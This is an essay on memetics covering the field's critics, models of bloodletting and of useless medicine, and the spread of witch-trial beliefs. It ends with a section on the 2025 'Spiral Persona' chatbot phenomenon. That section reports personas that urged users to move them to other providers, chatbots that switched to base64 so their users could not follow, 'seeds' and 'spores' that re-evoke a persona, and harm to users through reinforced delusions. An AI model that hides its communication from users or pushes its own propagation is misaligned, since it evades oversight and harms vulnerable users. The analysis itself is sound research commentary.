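Biologists have faced the same complaint about natural selection. They answer it by identifying an advantage independently, for example by predicting that dark moths will survive better on dark trees. Memeticists could do the same with nursery rhymes by asking people to learn old rhymes they had never heard, measuring which were easiest to remember, and then checking which had lasted longest in printed collections. If the memorable rhymes had lasted no longer than the others, the explanation would be wrong.

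This reply shows that memetic fitness can be a scientific idea, provided someone measures it. Fitness is also hard to predict when the theory specifies little about the conditions in which a meme will succeed. Chvaja argues that this was a particular weakness of claims that memes spread regardless of biological advantage. If a custom spreads independently of climate, food and disease, the theory predicts only that researchers will find no connection with them.

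### The anthropologists

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch, who described himself as "well-disposed" to memetics, thought its supporters had rediscovered something his own field had known for a century, that people acquire culture by learning and not through their genes. He also thought they were repeating the mistake of the diffusionists, early anthropologists who traced customs from one people to another as if each custom were a separate object. The diffusionists' critics showed that people who adopt a custom change it to fit the rest of their lives. Adam Kuper similarly objected that an idea about God makes sense only together with the other ideas of a particular religion.

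Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) called memetics "one of the bigger crocks hatched in recent decades".

Memeticists can answer Kuper by pointing to memeplexes, sets of memes that spread together. Chvaja notes the irony that this answer treats a religion as a group whose members succeed or fail together, although Dawkins built his theory of genes on arguments against group selection.

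Pocklington and Best replied more modestly. They conceded that religions and economic systems might be too complicated to study in this way for now, but thought that tunes, recipes and figures of speech were separate enough. That seems right, and it greatly reduces what memetics can explain. Bloch and Kuper were interested in kinship, ritual and belief, where their objection is strongest.

### The verdict of 2005

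New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What’s the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) summarises the verdict Edmonds himself gave in the journal's last issue. He distinguished a broad approach, which uses evolutionary models to study how things spread, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes. He thought the broad approach was continuing under other names but the narrow one had failed to produce substantive results. In his view, memeticists had mostly redescribed what people already knew, and had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed models.

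Edmonds supported his case with a graph in which mentions of memetics on Google Scholar peaked in 2001 and then fell. Tyler, a supporter of memetics, repeated the searches in November 2008 and found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He argued that Google Scholar had not yet indexed many recent papers when Edmonds made his graph, and he was probably right. But the count includes papers that attack memetics, and it doesn't show that any paper found what Edmonds had asked for.

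### Who copies whom

The broad approach owed much to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who had been developing mathematical models of culture since 1976. Their models track how common a custom is and take into account whom people learn from. The models don't require the custom to be a replicator.

One model in their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, describes conformity. Each learner observes three people, who follow one of two customs, and is more likely to side with the majority than chance alone would suggest. If p is the share of people who follow the first custom, the share in the next generation is

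p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D measures the strength of conformity, from 0 if learners copy one of the three at random to 1 if they always follow the majority. If D is 0.5, a custom that 60 per cent of people follow rises to 62.4 per cent, while one that 40 per cent follow falls to 37.6 per cent. Nothing in the equation describes the custom itself. The custom spreads because it is already common, so its success is no evidence that its content makes people copy it.

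Researchers could test such ideas in the laboratory. In experiments by McElreath and colleagues, people copied the more successful players when they knew who had succeeded, and the more common choice when everyone had done equally well. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from Papua New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out. They calculated that competition between groups could change culture over 500 to 1,000 years, too slowly to explain rapid changes.

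Blackmore objects that Boyd and Richerson still treat culture as something that evolved because it benefits human genes. She thinks memes escaped genetic control, and her example is contraception, which spreads even though people who use it have fewer children. But Boyd and Richerson's approach also allows for harmful customs. Copying successful people can be useful on the whole and still lead someone to copy their decision to have few children. In a 2019 post that Chvaja quotes, Blackmore wondered whether the two theories were the same and wrote that if they were, "I might as well give up on memetics!"

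Meanwhile, internet researchers such as Limor Shifman applied the word "meme" to the images and jokes that people share and alter online. They have produced far more empirical work than the Journal of Memetics did, but most of it doesn't test whether memes are replicators. Kate Distin had defended memes in a 2005 book, but she avoided the word almost entirely in her 2011 book on cultural evolution because she thought it would put readers off.

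### Dennett's defence, and what the failure refutes

Dennett continued to defend memes in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He replied to people who doubted that memes exist that words exist, and that words are "memes that can be pronounced". People learn words from one another, words have histories, and some die out while others spread. He also counted written words, cooking, dances and ways of making axes as memes.

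Chvaja complains that this list puts memes both inside and outside the head, which leaves the old dispute unresolved. A more serious problem is that nobody doubted that words exist. Most people say "bread" because they want bread, and we can explain why they keep saying it without giving the word a purpose of its own. Dennett's argument shows that some cultural items have lines of descent, but the meme's-eye view also requires the items' own features to explain why people pass them on. A review of Maria Kronfeldner's *Darwinian Creativity and Memetics* had already compared the field to a corpse "unaware that it is dead".

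Dennett had also been more cautious about the science than his reputation suggests. In 1995 he wrote that ideas may mutate too quickly, mix too freely and arise independently too often for anyone to trace their descent. He thought culture might still evolve by selection even if there could be no workable science of memes. This makes his position hard to refute, but it is coherent. Aunger pointed out that hardly anyone had tested these claims about mutation, mixing and independent origin.

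The journal's failure therefore counts heavily against the hope that memes would unify the study of culture. It is weaker evidence against the claim that some items spread because of their own effects on the people who carry them. Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists use it, and he says this doesn't reveal its objective quality. Memeticists had every reason to look for a conclusive case, so their lack of one suggests that good cases are hard to find. But 41 papers are a small search, and the people who studied the best candidates, chain letters, didn't need a general theory of memes to do so. Later defenders have narrowed the search further. Boudry, for example, applies the idea to practices that seem to benefit nobody.

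## Bloodletting and witch trials: two explanations of harmful practices

A custom that harms the people who follow it should be a good test of the meme's-eye view. Doctors bled patients for centuries, although bleeding generally did more harm than good. European courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, which nobody could have committed as the courts imagined it. Boudry and Steije Hofhuis argue that the beliefs behind the witch trials spread while harming the people who held them. The main explanations of bloodletting and other bad medicine do not involve memes.

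### Why so many peoples bled the sick

When George Washington fell ill in the winter of 1799, some of the best doctors in the country drained a large part of his blood, and he died. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier tells this story in *Toward The Seamless Integration Of The Sciences* (2014) and gives the explanation historians usually prefer, the prestige of ancient physicians. Galen, the most influential of them, recommended bleeding even for haemorrhage. If prestige is the whole explanation, later doctors would have accepted almost any other treatment Galen had favoured.

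Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, compared this explanation with two others: that bloodletting worked, and that the idea appeals to human minds. They searched eHRAF, a large database of ethnographic reports, and found that many unrelated cultures practised bloodletting. Native North Americans did it with small bows and arrows, Australians mostly with stones, and some African peoples with horns. Most of these peoples had never heard of Galen. They also bled patients for different complaints, which we would not expect if each had discovered an illness that bleeding cures.

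The researchers then ran transmission chains with American participants, most of whom did not believe in bloodletting. In one case, the first person read about a man in an Amazonian tribe whose headache kept him from hunting a bird he needed for a ritual. He accidentally cut himself with a stone, and the next day his headache was better. After a distraction, the participant retold the story from memory, and the next person read that version. After several retellings, the man in some of the stories had cut himself on purpose, and the cut had cured him.

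As in other transmission chains, selection can't explain the change, so people must have altered the story as they retold it. Mercier notes that they need not have believed it. They may have been trying to make the plot coherent, since a cut that has nothing to do with the headache is an odd thing to put in a story. Americans may also have heard that doctors used to bleed people, and so recognised bloodletting as Sperber's copyists recognised a star. Participants who had never heard of the practice would provide a better test. The survey partly makes up for this weakness, because the peoples who invented bloodletting had not already heard of it.

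A newer experiment, *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026), supports the broader idea that appeal alone can sustain a useless practice. The only appeal was visual similarity, yet costly and ineffective solutions persisted without any hidden benefit such as greater confidence or social cohesion. The researchers add that most experiments on cultural improvement give people immediate and accurate feedback, which patients rarely get from a medicine.

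Appeal therefore explains well why people keep inventing bloodletting. It explains less well why bleeding became the main treatment in Europe and North America and later fell out of use, because a universal habit of mind should have been much the same in every place and period. Galen's prestige may still explain a good deal of the European history.

### Cures that spread because they fail

Patients who use a useless treatment stay ill and keep using it where other people can see, which gives it one advantage over a good treatment. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models this idea mathematically. In the model, sick people copy a treatment from other users at a constant rate, without knowing whether it works, and give it up sooner if they are slow to recover. More people therefore abandon a useless treatment, but those who persist display it for longer.

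In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use the treatment only while they are ill. The average number of people who copy a user is

w = 12/(R + h + 0.024)

A sick user converts others at a rate of 12 a year. R is the rate of recovery, h is the rate at which users give up the treatment, and 0.024 is the death rate. All are rates per year, so an R of 6 means that the illness would last two months on average if nothing else ended it. The rate of giving up depends on recovery:

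h = 40.17 × e^(−R/2)

Without treatment R is 6, and a useless treatment leaves it at 6, with h at 2 and w at 12/8.024, or 1.50. A treatment that doubles the speed of recovery raises R to 12. Hardly anyone gives it up, since h falls to 0.1, but most users soon recover and stop displaying it, so w is only 0.99. A treatment that slows recovery by a third lowers R to 4 and raises h to 5.4, which makes w 1.27. As with chain letters, the dividing line is a w of 1, so the useless and harmful treatments spread and the good one slowly dies out.

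The researchers assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and chose the figure of 40.17 so that a completely useless cure would do best. If patients gave up a treatment ten times as readily, the useless cure would gain 0.46 converts and the good one 0.92. The result also depends on when people display the treatment, which the next table varies while keeping the original rates. In the middle column, people who have recovered still convert others, at a tenth of the rate of sick users. In the last column, only sick people display the treatment, but those who recover fall ill again after an average of six months.

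| Treatment | One illness, displayed only while ill | One illness, also displayed after recovery | Recurring illness, displayed only while ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows recovery by a third | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| Useless | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Doubles the speed of recovery | 0.99 | 11.27 | 15.40 |

The good cure now wins easily. In the middle column, people who recover with it go on displaying it for more than eight years on average, because they have little reason to give it up. Ineffective remedies therefore have an advantage mostly when people use them once and then forget them. Tying a scorpion to the finger it has stung, one of the folk cures that Tanaka and colleagues mention, would fit the model well.

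The assumption that people copy whatever they see is also open to doubt, because a sick person can ask which remedies work. Tanaka and colleagues reply that the answers are unreliable, since a neighbour may have had a different illness or recovered without help. They cite evidence of indiscriminate copying in pottery designs, babies' names and dog breeds, but these are matters of taste, and people have more reason to be careful with medicine. Still, asking around might not help much. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) argues that people hear a biased selection of results.

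Tanaka and colleagues reject selfish memes as an explanation of bad medicine because they think it would require people to prefer treatments that fail. But a meme can spread without anyone preferring it. In their own model, a useless cure gains converts because patients stay ill and keep using it, which gives other people more time to see it and copy it. This harms the patients and benefits no one. Such a cure is very close to what Dawkins meant by a trait that is advantageous to itself. If the mechanism operates in real life, it is a better example of the meme's-eye view than many that memeticists have offered.

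The model doesn't fit bloodletting particularly well. It doesn't explain why people would bleed patients rather than feed them rotting snakes, once a treatment for leprosy. It also describes remedies that sufferers pick up from one another, whereas European physicians learned bloodletting from teachers and books. The survey and the story chains are evidence about bloodletting itself, and they favour the explanation from appeal. The model has no such evidence behind it, but it makes a testable prediction. Remedies that people use only while ill should be worse, on average, than those they keep using when well. If appeal is all that matters, there should be no such difference.

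### How one witch trial led to others

Midgley also used the witch hunts as an argument against memetics. She wrote that historians have to examine what people wanted and feared to understand the hunts, and that talk of memes explains nothing. Hofhuis and Boudry agree with her about the fears, and think the persecutors sincerely believed that witches threatened their communities. But they also think that sincere fear does not explain the content of the beliefs.

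Europeans had long believed in harmful magic. In the fifteenth century, first in the western Alps, that belief joined several others to form what historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft. According to this concept, the Devil seduced people, especially women, into serving him and gave them the power to cause disease and ruin harvests. It also held that they flew at night to gatherings called sabbats, where they met other witches and received instructions. Because all this supposedly happened in secret, authorities treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime and set aside the normal limits on torture.

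Together these beliefs turned one accusation into many. When hail fell or a cow died, villagers suspected somebody with a reputation for magic. The suspect usually confessed under torture. Interrogators then demanded the names of others who had been at the sabbats where witches supposedly met. Since witches were also thought to fly, the people named might live in towns many miles away.

The confessions also seemed to prove the beliefs true. The historian Brian Levack, whom Hofhuis and Boudry cite, suggests that interrogators took their questions from manuals and sometimes added a new detail, which later manuals repeated as fact. A tortured suspect's account of the sabbat resembled the manual because the questions had come from it. The account passes Godfrey-Smith's test for a replicate, even though the suspect was only trying to make the pain stop.

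Arithmetic like that for chain letters shows why the number of names mattered. Suppose a court arrests and tortures one in every 20 people whom suspects name (an invented figure). If each suspect names 20 people, each arrest leads to one more, and the hunt continues at a steady rate. If each names 60, each arrest leads to three more, and there are 81 new arrests in the fourth round after the first arrest. Real hunts would grow more slowly, because suspects often name the same people and a town has only so many inhabitants.

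Something of this kind happened around 1590 in the German city of Trier and the surrounding countryside. After years of bad weather, a boy told investigators about a sabbat he had attended and the people he had seen there. Inquisitors elsewhere had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from a suspect, but one suspect here gave 60. The authorities burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself.

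The hunt did Trier no good, but it spread the city's ideas about witches. News sheets, chronicles and sermons reported the trials across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part in them, wrote a widely used book on how to prosecute witches. Claims of large sabbats, child witnesses and low standards of proof became more common in witch hunts. Similar hunts followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg.

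Hofhuis and Boudry contrast this with the province of Holland, where the sabbat, if people mentioned it at all, was a small dance held nearby by a few witches. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions, so people elsewhere had little to report. Beliefs that happened to cause large hunts got more publicity, and prosecutors elsewhere adopted them. After this had happened several times, the beliefs that survived were very effective at causing hunts.

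### Whether anybody planned it

The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the witch-hunting system was "too well designed" not to have a hidden purpose. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that it looks designed, but doubt that anyone understood the design. Their best evidence is the Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer, who wrote the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches. He barely mentioned the witches' sabbat, although belief in it would later do most to enlarge the hunts, and a long lull in persecution followed his book. Other historians have suggested that the sabbat didn't suit his scholastic format, or that he disliked stories in which men attended too. But if he had understood how much the sabbat could enlarge the hunts, he would probably have written more about it.

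The evidence for selection is less complete. VanArsdale could count how many chain letters had a certain postscript before and after it took over. ProSocial World's *Witch Hunting* describes new variants of witch belief that continually appeared and mostly vanished, but its evidence is a few famous hunts rather than counts of the variants. In Wiesensteig, for example, reports of a sabbat with dozens of witches led to 62 executions in 1562, and large persecutions followed elsewhere.

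Prosecutors' imitation of Trier also has a more ordinary explanation. To someone who already believed in witches, the city's hundreds of confessions were evidence that its methods worked. Prosecutors may therefore have chosen those methods deliberately, in which case their own goal of finding witches would have guided the selection. Nobody needed to intend that the methods would produce confessions whether or not witches existed.

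Hofhuis and Boudry make a strong case against the older theories that witch trials served some group's interests. The surviving documents contain warnings about witches but no plans to subordinate women or the poor. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women were often among the accusers. The property of executed witches seldom went to their persecutors, and trials were expensive. The historian Wolfgang Behringer found that the work distressed most of the commissioners who conducted trials in Bavaria.

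The community didn't gain either. Panics set neighbours against one another, and large hunts seldom struck the same place twice, so towns that hunted witches had little opportunity to outcompete towns that didn't. Hofhuis and Boudry also reject pure chance as an explanation, because the beliefs fit together too well.

They compare the end of the hunts to diseases that become less deadly after killing too many of their hosts. The enormous hunts of the early seventeenth century provoked resistance and better criticism of the courts, and from the 1630s persecutions tended to become milder. The comparison is apt but proves little, since people may turn against any disastrous policy, whatever made them adopt it.

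### Rival churches

*Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) argues that churches did gain from prosecuting witches. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant clergy competed for followers across much of Europe. Many ordinary people feared witches and wanted the authorities to act. By prosecuting witches, a church could show them that it had the will and the power to protect them from the Devil. In Spain and Italy, where nearly everyone was firmly Catholic, the church had less need to win followers this way and could use inquisitions against its few rivals.

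To test this, the two economists collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They lacked good figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they used 424 battles in Europe's religious wars as a measure of competition. Trials and battles both began to increase around 1520, rose sharply around 1555 and fell steeply around 1650, after the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire.

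Leeson and Russ compared countries decade by decade and found that each additional battle was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried. The figure fell to about 3 per cent once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. At that rate, ten more battles in a decade are associated with about 36 per cent more people tried. Trials in a given decade had no significant association with battles in the next two decades, as expected if competition led to trials and not the reverse. Bad weather, a popular explanation of the hunts, had no significant effect in their data.

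These numbers are better evidence about when and where trials happened than anything Hofhuis and Boudry offer. But battles alone accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the number of people tried. Switzerland tried 9,796 people, nearly a quarter of the total, but had only four battles, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. The trials also peaked around 1590 and 1610, during a lull in the fighting. Leeson and Russ describe these years as a religious cold war, in which rivalry continued without many battles. They may be right, but in that case battles are a poor measure of rivalry in the years when trials peaked.

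More seriously, the data do not show whether churches won or kept any followers by prosecuting witches. In Trier the advertising seems to have backfired, since Hofhuis and Boudry report that Protestants used the hunt to discredit the Catholic city. War can also encourage trials by making people poorer and more afraid.

Some of Leeson and Russ's examples fit both theories. In 1628 Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Bamberg and Würzburg were already doing so. Leeson and Russ take this as pressure to match a rival church. But Hofhuis and Boudry would also expect this request, since the people of Wertheim had heard about large hunts elsewhere and wanted one of their own.

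Leeson and Russ object to explanations based on torture because European courts used it regularly from the early thirteenth century until the late eighteenth, long before and after the great hunts. This is a good objection to torture as the sole cause, but a weaker one against Hofhuis and Boudry, who argue that torture became so dangerous when combined with belief in the sabbat and night flight. But their theory doesn't explain why Portugal executed only seven witches. Religious rivalry may explain why authorities in some places were willing to prosecute, while beliefs about sabbats and accomplices explain why the prosecutions grew once they began.

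### Witches without trials

An attraction theorist would start with the belief in harmful magic. Anthropologists have found witch-hunting among many non-Western peoples, and Leeson and Russ quote a historian who thinks every European village had several reputed witches. When a child falls ill for no visible reason, a neighbour's malice comes easily to mind as an explanation. People in different places could arrive at it independently, as they seem to have done with bloodletting.

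But this belief was common for centuries before the great hunts. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. An attractor that is present everywhere can't explain why 60 per cent of the prosecutions in the great age of witch trials took place between 1560 and 1630, or why more than half took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg. Attraction theorists could appeal to local causes, as they can with Renaissance portraits, but then those causes would explain most of the pattern.

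The cumulative concept can also be traced from its beginnings in one region through manuals and news reports. If the full sabbat were the form minds favoured, Dutch villagers should have enlarged their small local dance into a vast assembly. Hofhuis and Boudry's account of Holland gives no sign that they did. Attraction is thus the best explanation of the belief in harmful magic, while copying better explains the learned beliefs that made the trials so deadly.

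As a further test, historians could compare what suspects confessed freely with what they confessed under torture or in answer to leading questions. If the idea of the sabbat comes naturally to frightened people, its details should appear in both kinds of confession, including those from places that the manuals had not reached. If suspects were repeating the interrogators' version, the details should follow the manuals.

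### Which harmful customs count as parasites

In their 2018 paper, Boudry and Hofhuis use the witch trials to answer Millikan's challenge about how a cultural item could have purposes of its own. They deliberately limit their answer, rejecting both "panmemetics", their term for the view that all of culture consists of selfish agents, and the milder view that any custom that reduces biological fitness is a parasite. The milder view would count contraception as a parasite, although people use it because they want fewer children.

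Boudry and Hofhuis reserve the term for certain systems of false belief that spread regardless of the interests of the people who hold them. False belief matters because it lets people act from good motives against their own interests. The citizens of Trier wanted to be safe, but because of what they believed about witches, they acted in a way that endangered them all and spread the beliefs to other towns.

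Bloodletting also harmed people through a false belief, but that alone doesn't make it a parasite in this sense. The cultural survey suggests that people kept reinventing it, and the story chains suggest why. Neither is evidence that selection shaped the idea to spread at patients' expense. For that, historians would have to show, for instance, that medical theories that called for more bleeding when a patient got worse displaced theories that called for stopping.

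Dennett replied in 2018 that he agreed with nearly all of this. He praised the account of the witch hunts for explaining a well-designed evil without villains. He also agreed that nobody needs a separate science of memetics. Biologists find the concept of a predator useful without a science of "predatorology", and historians can likewise use the meme's-eye view on occasion.

In response to Millikan's challenge, Dennett added that the mind's purposes can already differ from those of genes. Evolution gave animals desires that only roughly match what is good for their genes, so an animal may steadily pursue something that does not benefit them. Parasites such as the lancet fluke exploit the mechanisms behind such desires, and memes might too.

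He objected only to the word "panmemetics", which he thought implied that only items that evolve blindly are memes. He also counts items that people design, as breeders designed the dachshund. Boudry and Hofhuis's narrower use of "meme" is more helpful to a historian because it separates practices that people's wishes largely explain from those they don't. Breeders' wishes explain much more about the dachshund than the wishes of the authorities in Trier explain about a witch hunt that killed one of its own judges.

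## Chatbot personas that users carried from one conversation to another

The beliefs behind the Trier witch trials needed people at every step, to extract confessions, print news sheets and write manuals. Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, argued that machines were beginning to take over this kind of work. Printing presses and car factories make thousands of copies from a template but can't choose what to copy, whereas she thought computers were starting to choose as well. She called digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select a third replicator, after genes and memes.

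Blackmore's examples were programs that recombined old texts into new essays or poems, and search engines. These examples were weak because people wrote the pages that a search engine found and engineers decided how to rank them. She conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting. She told one reader that the crucial step would come when artificial systems looked for information "for their own purposes". *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), by a former enthusiast for memes, had already dismissed an earlier version of the argument as handwaving.

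A language model learns to continue text by training on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet, so it can imitate many kinds of writer. The prompt, the text a user gives it, determines which kind it imitates. *Agentic Language Model Memes*, a 2020 forum post, predicted more specifically that some prompts would evoke a character persuasive enough to get people to share the prompt. People would still do the copying, altering prompts as they shared them, and the most shareable versions would become the most common. Later models would train on pages full of these prompts and imitate the character more readily.

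According to the post, GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was not capable of this, partly because it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. One reader replied that the closest existing thing was a chain letter.

### The personas of spring 2025

Five years later, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described something that looked much like the forecast. At the start of April 2025, ChatGPT users began announcing on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened". It now had a name and a personality, and it wrote about consciousness, recursion and especially spirals. Many users then posted long manifestos the chatbot had written, often decorated with alchemical symbols. After moderators removed such posts, some users set up new forums for them. By the summer, chatbots were writing almost everything that some accounts posted.

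Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas. Nearly all the cases she found began with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. She suspected that an update OpenAI made to it on 27 March was the cause.

Two kinds of text could carry a persona into another conversation. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke a persona of this type in anybody's chatbot. They also saved "spores", longer files that described one particular persona so it could continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona of this type.

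She looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand because she did not want to rely on AI systems to investigate themselves. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

Because she searched public posts, her sample contains only personas whose users posted about them, so nobody can estimate from it how often a persona leads its user to post. She also found few complete transcripts. Without the start of a chat, nobody can tell whether the user or the chatbot first brought up spirals, or first suggested telling the world about them.

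The sample is also a poor guide to harm. Lopez called a persona parasitic only if it harmed its user, and she thought most personas did, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. One reader objected that she had no data to support "most". Another described a state lasting from April to late June, with grandiose delusions and little appetite, which other readers recognised as mania. That is a serious harm, but one account is not enough to establish how common it was.

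### Three explanations

Lopez took seriously the possibility that the personas were trying to spread. Chatbots often suggested that users also set them up with another provider. In one exchange between two chatbots, both switched to base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so their users presumably could no longer follow. The coded text contained errors that ordinary encoding software would not make, so the models had probably encoded it themselves.

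This apparent planning could simply be imitation of fiction. Stories about machines that wake up and talk in secret are common, and a model that has learned to continue such stories will produce secret codes whether or not it has any aim. A persona with a real aim should also press users to post even when they have shown no interest in awakened machines, and it should change its methods when one stops working. Lopez's sample can't show whether personas press uninterested users, because it leaves out the users who never posted.

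Selection could make personas appear to seek their own spread without any planning. If only some texts happen to make users post them, those texts will fill the forums. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, argues that the pattern of text is then what gets copied, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could be gentle and sincere even if the pattern harms users as it spreads, so a chatbot's kind words are not evidence that the pattern is harmless.

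This version makes testable predictions. Patterns should specialise, some in keeping one user talking for months and others in getting users to post a great deal. The second group should be more harmful, because its spread no longer depends on a user who has already posted the manifesto. Features that help a pattern spread, such as requests for continuity between chats, should persist from model to model, while decorative features such as spirals should change over time. According to *Persona Parasitology*, it would count against strong selection if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, with the same style and the same sort of users.

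The remaining possibility is that very little passed from one conversation to another. GPT-4o may have tended to drift towards mystical talk in long, loosely directed chats, so that thousands of users reached the same themes separately. Lopez herself reported evidence for this. Some users were upset to see what they took for their own discoveries in other people's posts, and thought somebody had leaked or stolen them. If drift is the explanation, the themes should appear even in conversations that no seed could have reached. They should also depend on the model, and new cases should stop appearing once it is no longer available.

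### Texts passed from model to model

Researchers can test for drift by giving language models the transmission chain experiments that psychologists use with people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) did this early on with ChatGPT-3 in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. In five experiments, they had the model retell stories from earlier studies of human participants. Like people, it tended to keep details that were negative, social or threatening, that fitted gender stereotypes, or that broke the rules of biology.

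The study is now mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date, and it measured only which parts of a story survived. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted what the retellers added, and 1,068 people rated the emotions in the stories. The emotions stayed stable, perhaps because new material made up for what was lost.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and 20 human-written texts, such as scientific abstracts. In each chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. Its output then went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. Five runs of each combination of model, text and task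 produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. As in any such chain, there was no selection.

The researchers scored each text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after 50 steps from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads towards I/(1 − s), which they called the attractor's position, with 1 − s as its strength. By these definitions, the collection of stars and scribbles had an attractor at 80 per cent stars, with a strength of 0.25.

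Perez and colleagues found an attractor in this sense for every combination of model, task and property. The attractor for toxicity was the strongest, and toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Attraction was weakest when the models had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they continued the text. The direction of change sometimes depended on the model. Texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Comparing models on a single reply could also be misleading. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after one step, but the Llama texts were much less toxic after nine.

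The word "attractor" slightly overstates what this measure shows. A strength of 1 means only that the end of a chain doesn't depend on its beginning, so the final texts could still be widely scattered. With the Llama models, positivity scores ended up in two separate clusters, which a single position can't describe. The term fits toxicity much better, because those scores gathered in one narrow peak.

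These chains make it plausible that a long, aimless chat will drift further than a request to summarise a report. They don't explain the spirals, because the researchers measured the texts' tone, difficulty and length but not their subject matter.

### Claude talking to Claude

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided evidence about what chatbots talk about. Its researchers had connected pairs of Claude models and left them to talk without a task. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalled that nearly all of them took the same course. The models turned almost at once to consciousness and philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and ended in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. The transcript in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with little but "Namaste", folded-hands emojis and descriptions of silence.

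Anthropic had not deliberately trained its models to do this. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes the company's finding that even in tests where the models were given specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

No user was there to paste in a seed. A reader of Lopez's post pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was probably trained on nothing written after January 2025, while the first records of GPT-4o's talk of spirals date from April. The Claude models are therefore very unlikely to have picked up the theme from the posts that Lopez collected.

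The likeness between GPT-4o and Claude may still come from common sources in their training data rather than from users who carried seeds from chat to chat. Both companies' models were presumably trained on a great deal of mystical writing and on stories about conscious machines. Other readers pointed to strange AI conversations that people had been posting for years, and one had published a sample from 2023 in which a Llama model broke off a story to write about its own workings.

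A later set of conversations suggests that the themes depend on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models, up to Claude Mythos Preview of 2026. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations and 35 per cent of Opus 4's. For the later Opus 4.6, the most common topic was performativity, at about 46 per cent, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50 per cent. The models were talking with each other rather than handing on a text, so this isn't a transmission chain like those of Perez and colleagues. But the newer models also settled on particular subjects, and these were different, so the mystical talk of some models in 2025 isn't an outcome that every language model must reach.

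The decline of the Spiral Personas supports the same conclusion. Lopez saw the posts fall off in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although it restored the model within days after users campaigned for it. A reader of *Persona Parasitology* later observed that the model's final withdrawal seemed to have ended new cases on any large scale, though this was an impression rather than a count. If it is right, the seeds did badly without GPT-4o, the model that had least needed them to produce the personas, and the patterns did not branch into the specialised forms that selection should have produced.

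That reader explained GPT-4o's habit differently. Vaguely spiritual writing keeps some people talking for a very long time, and a company that trains its model on users' approval or attention may unintentionally reward such writing. In that case selection did occur, but it acted on the model's behaviour during training, and the company's measure of success was the selective pressure.

### What the seeds carried

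Drift explains why so many personas were alike, but not how a user got the same character back in a new chat. Copying certainly mattered there. A spore could hold a persona's name, history and way of speaking. One reader said that a short string of symbols brought back the same persona on models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. Models that reason at length before they answer tended to drop the character.

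Seeds are closer to Sperber's star. Another reader wrote a new seed in the general style of Lopez's examples, and it seemed to work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If almost any text about mirrors, veils and recursion works, the seed mostly triggers something the model can already produce, and the model supplies the details.

Lopez's test of the symbols shows how much meaning a model can supply. She asked several models to translate a message that one chatbot had written for another, almost entirely in emojis and mathematical signs. Most found a message about reflection, connection and escape from constraint. Gemini took one line to mean that thinking should not divide ideas into compartments. Kimi K2 found a warning against treating ideas like canned goods, since nobody can keep fresh thought in "triple-sealed jars". Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed something,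 but not very accurately.

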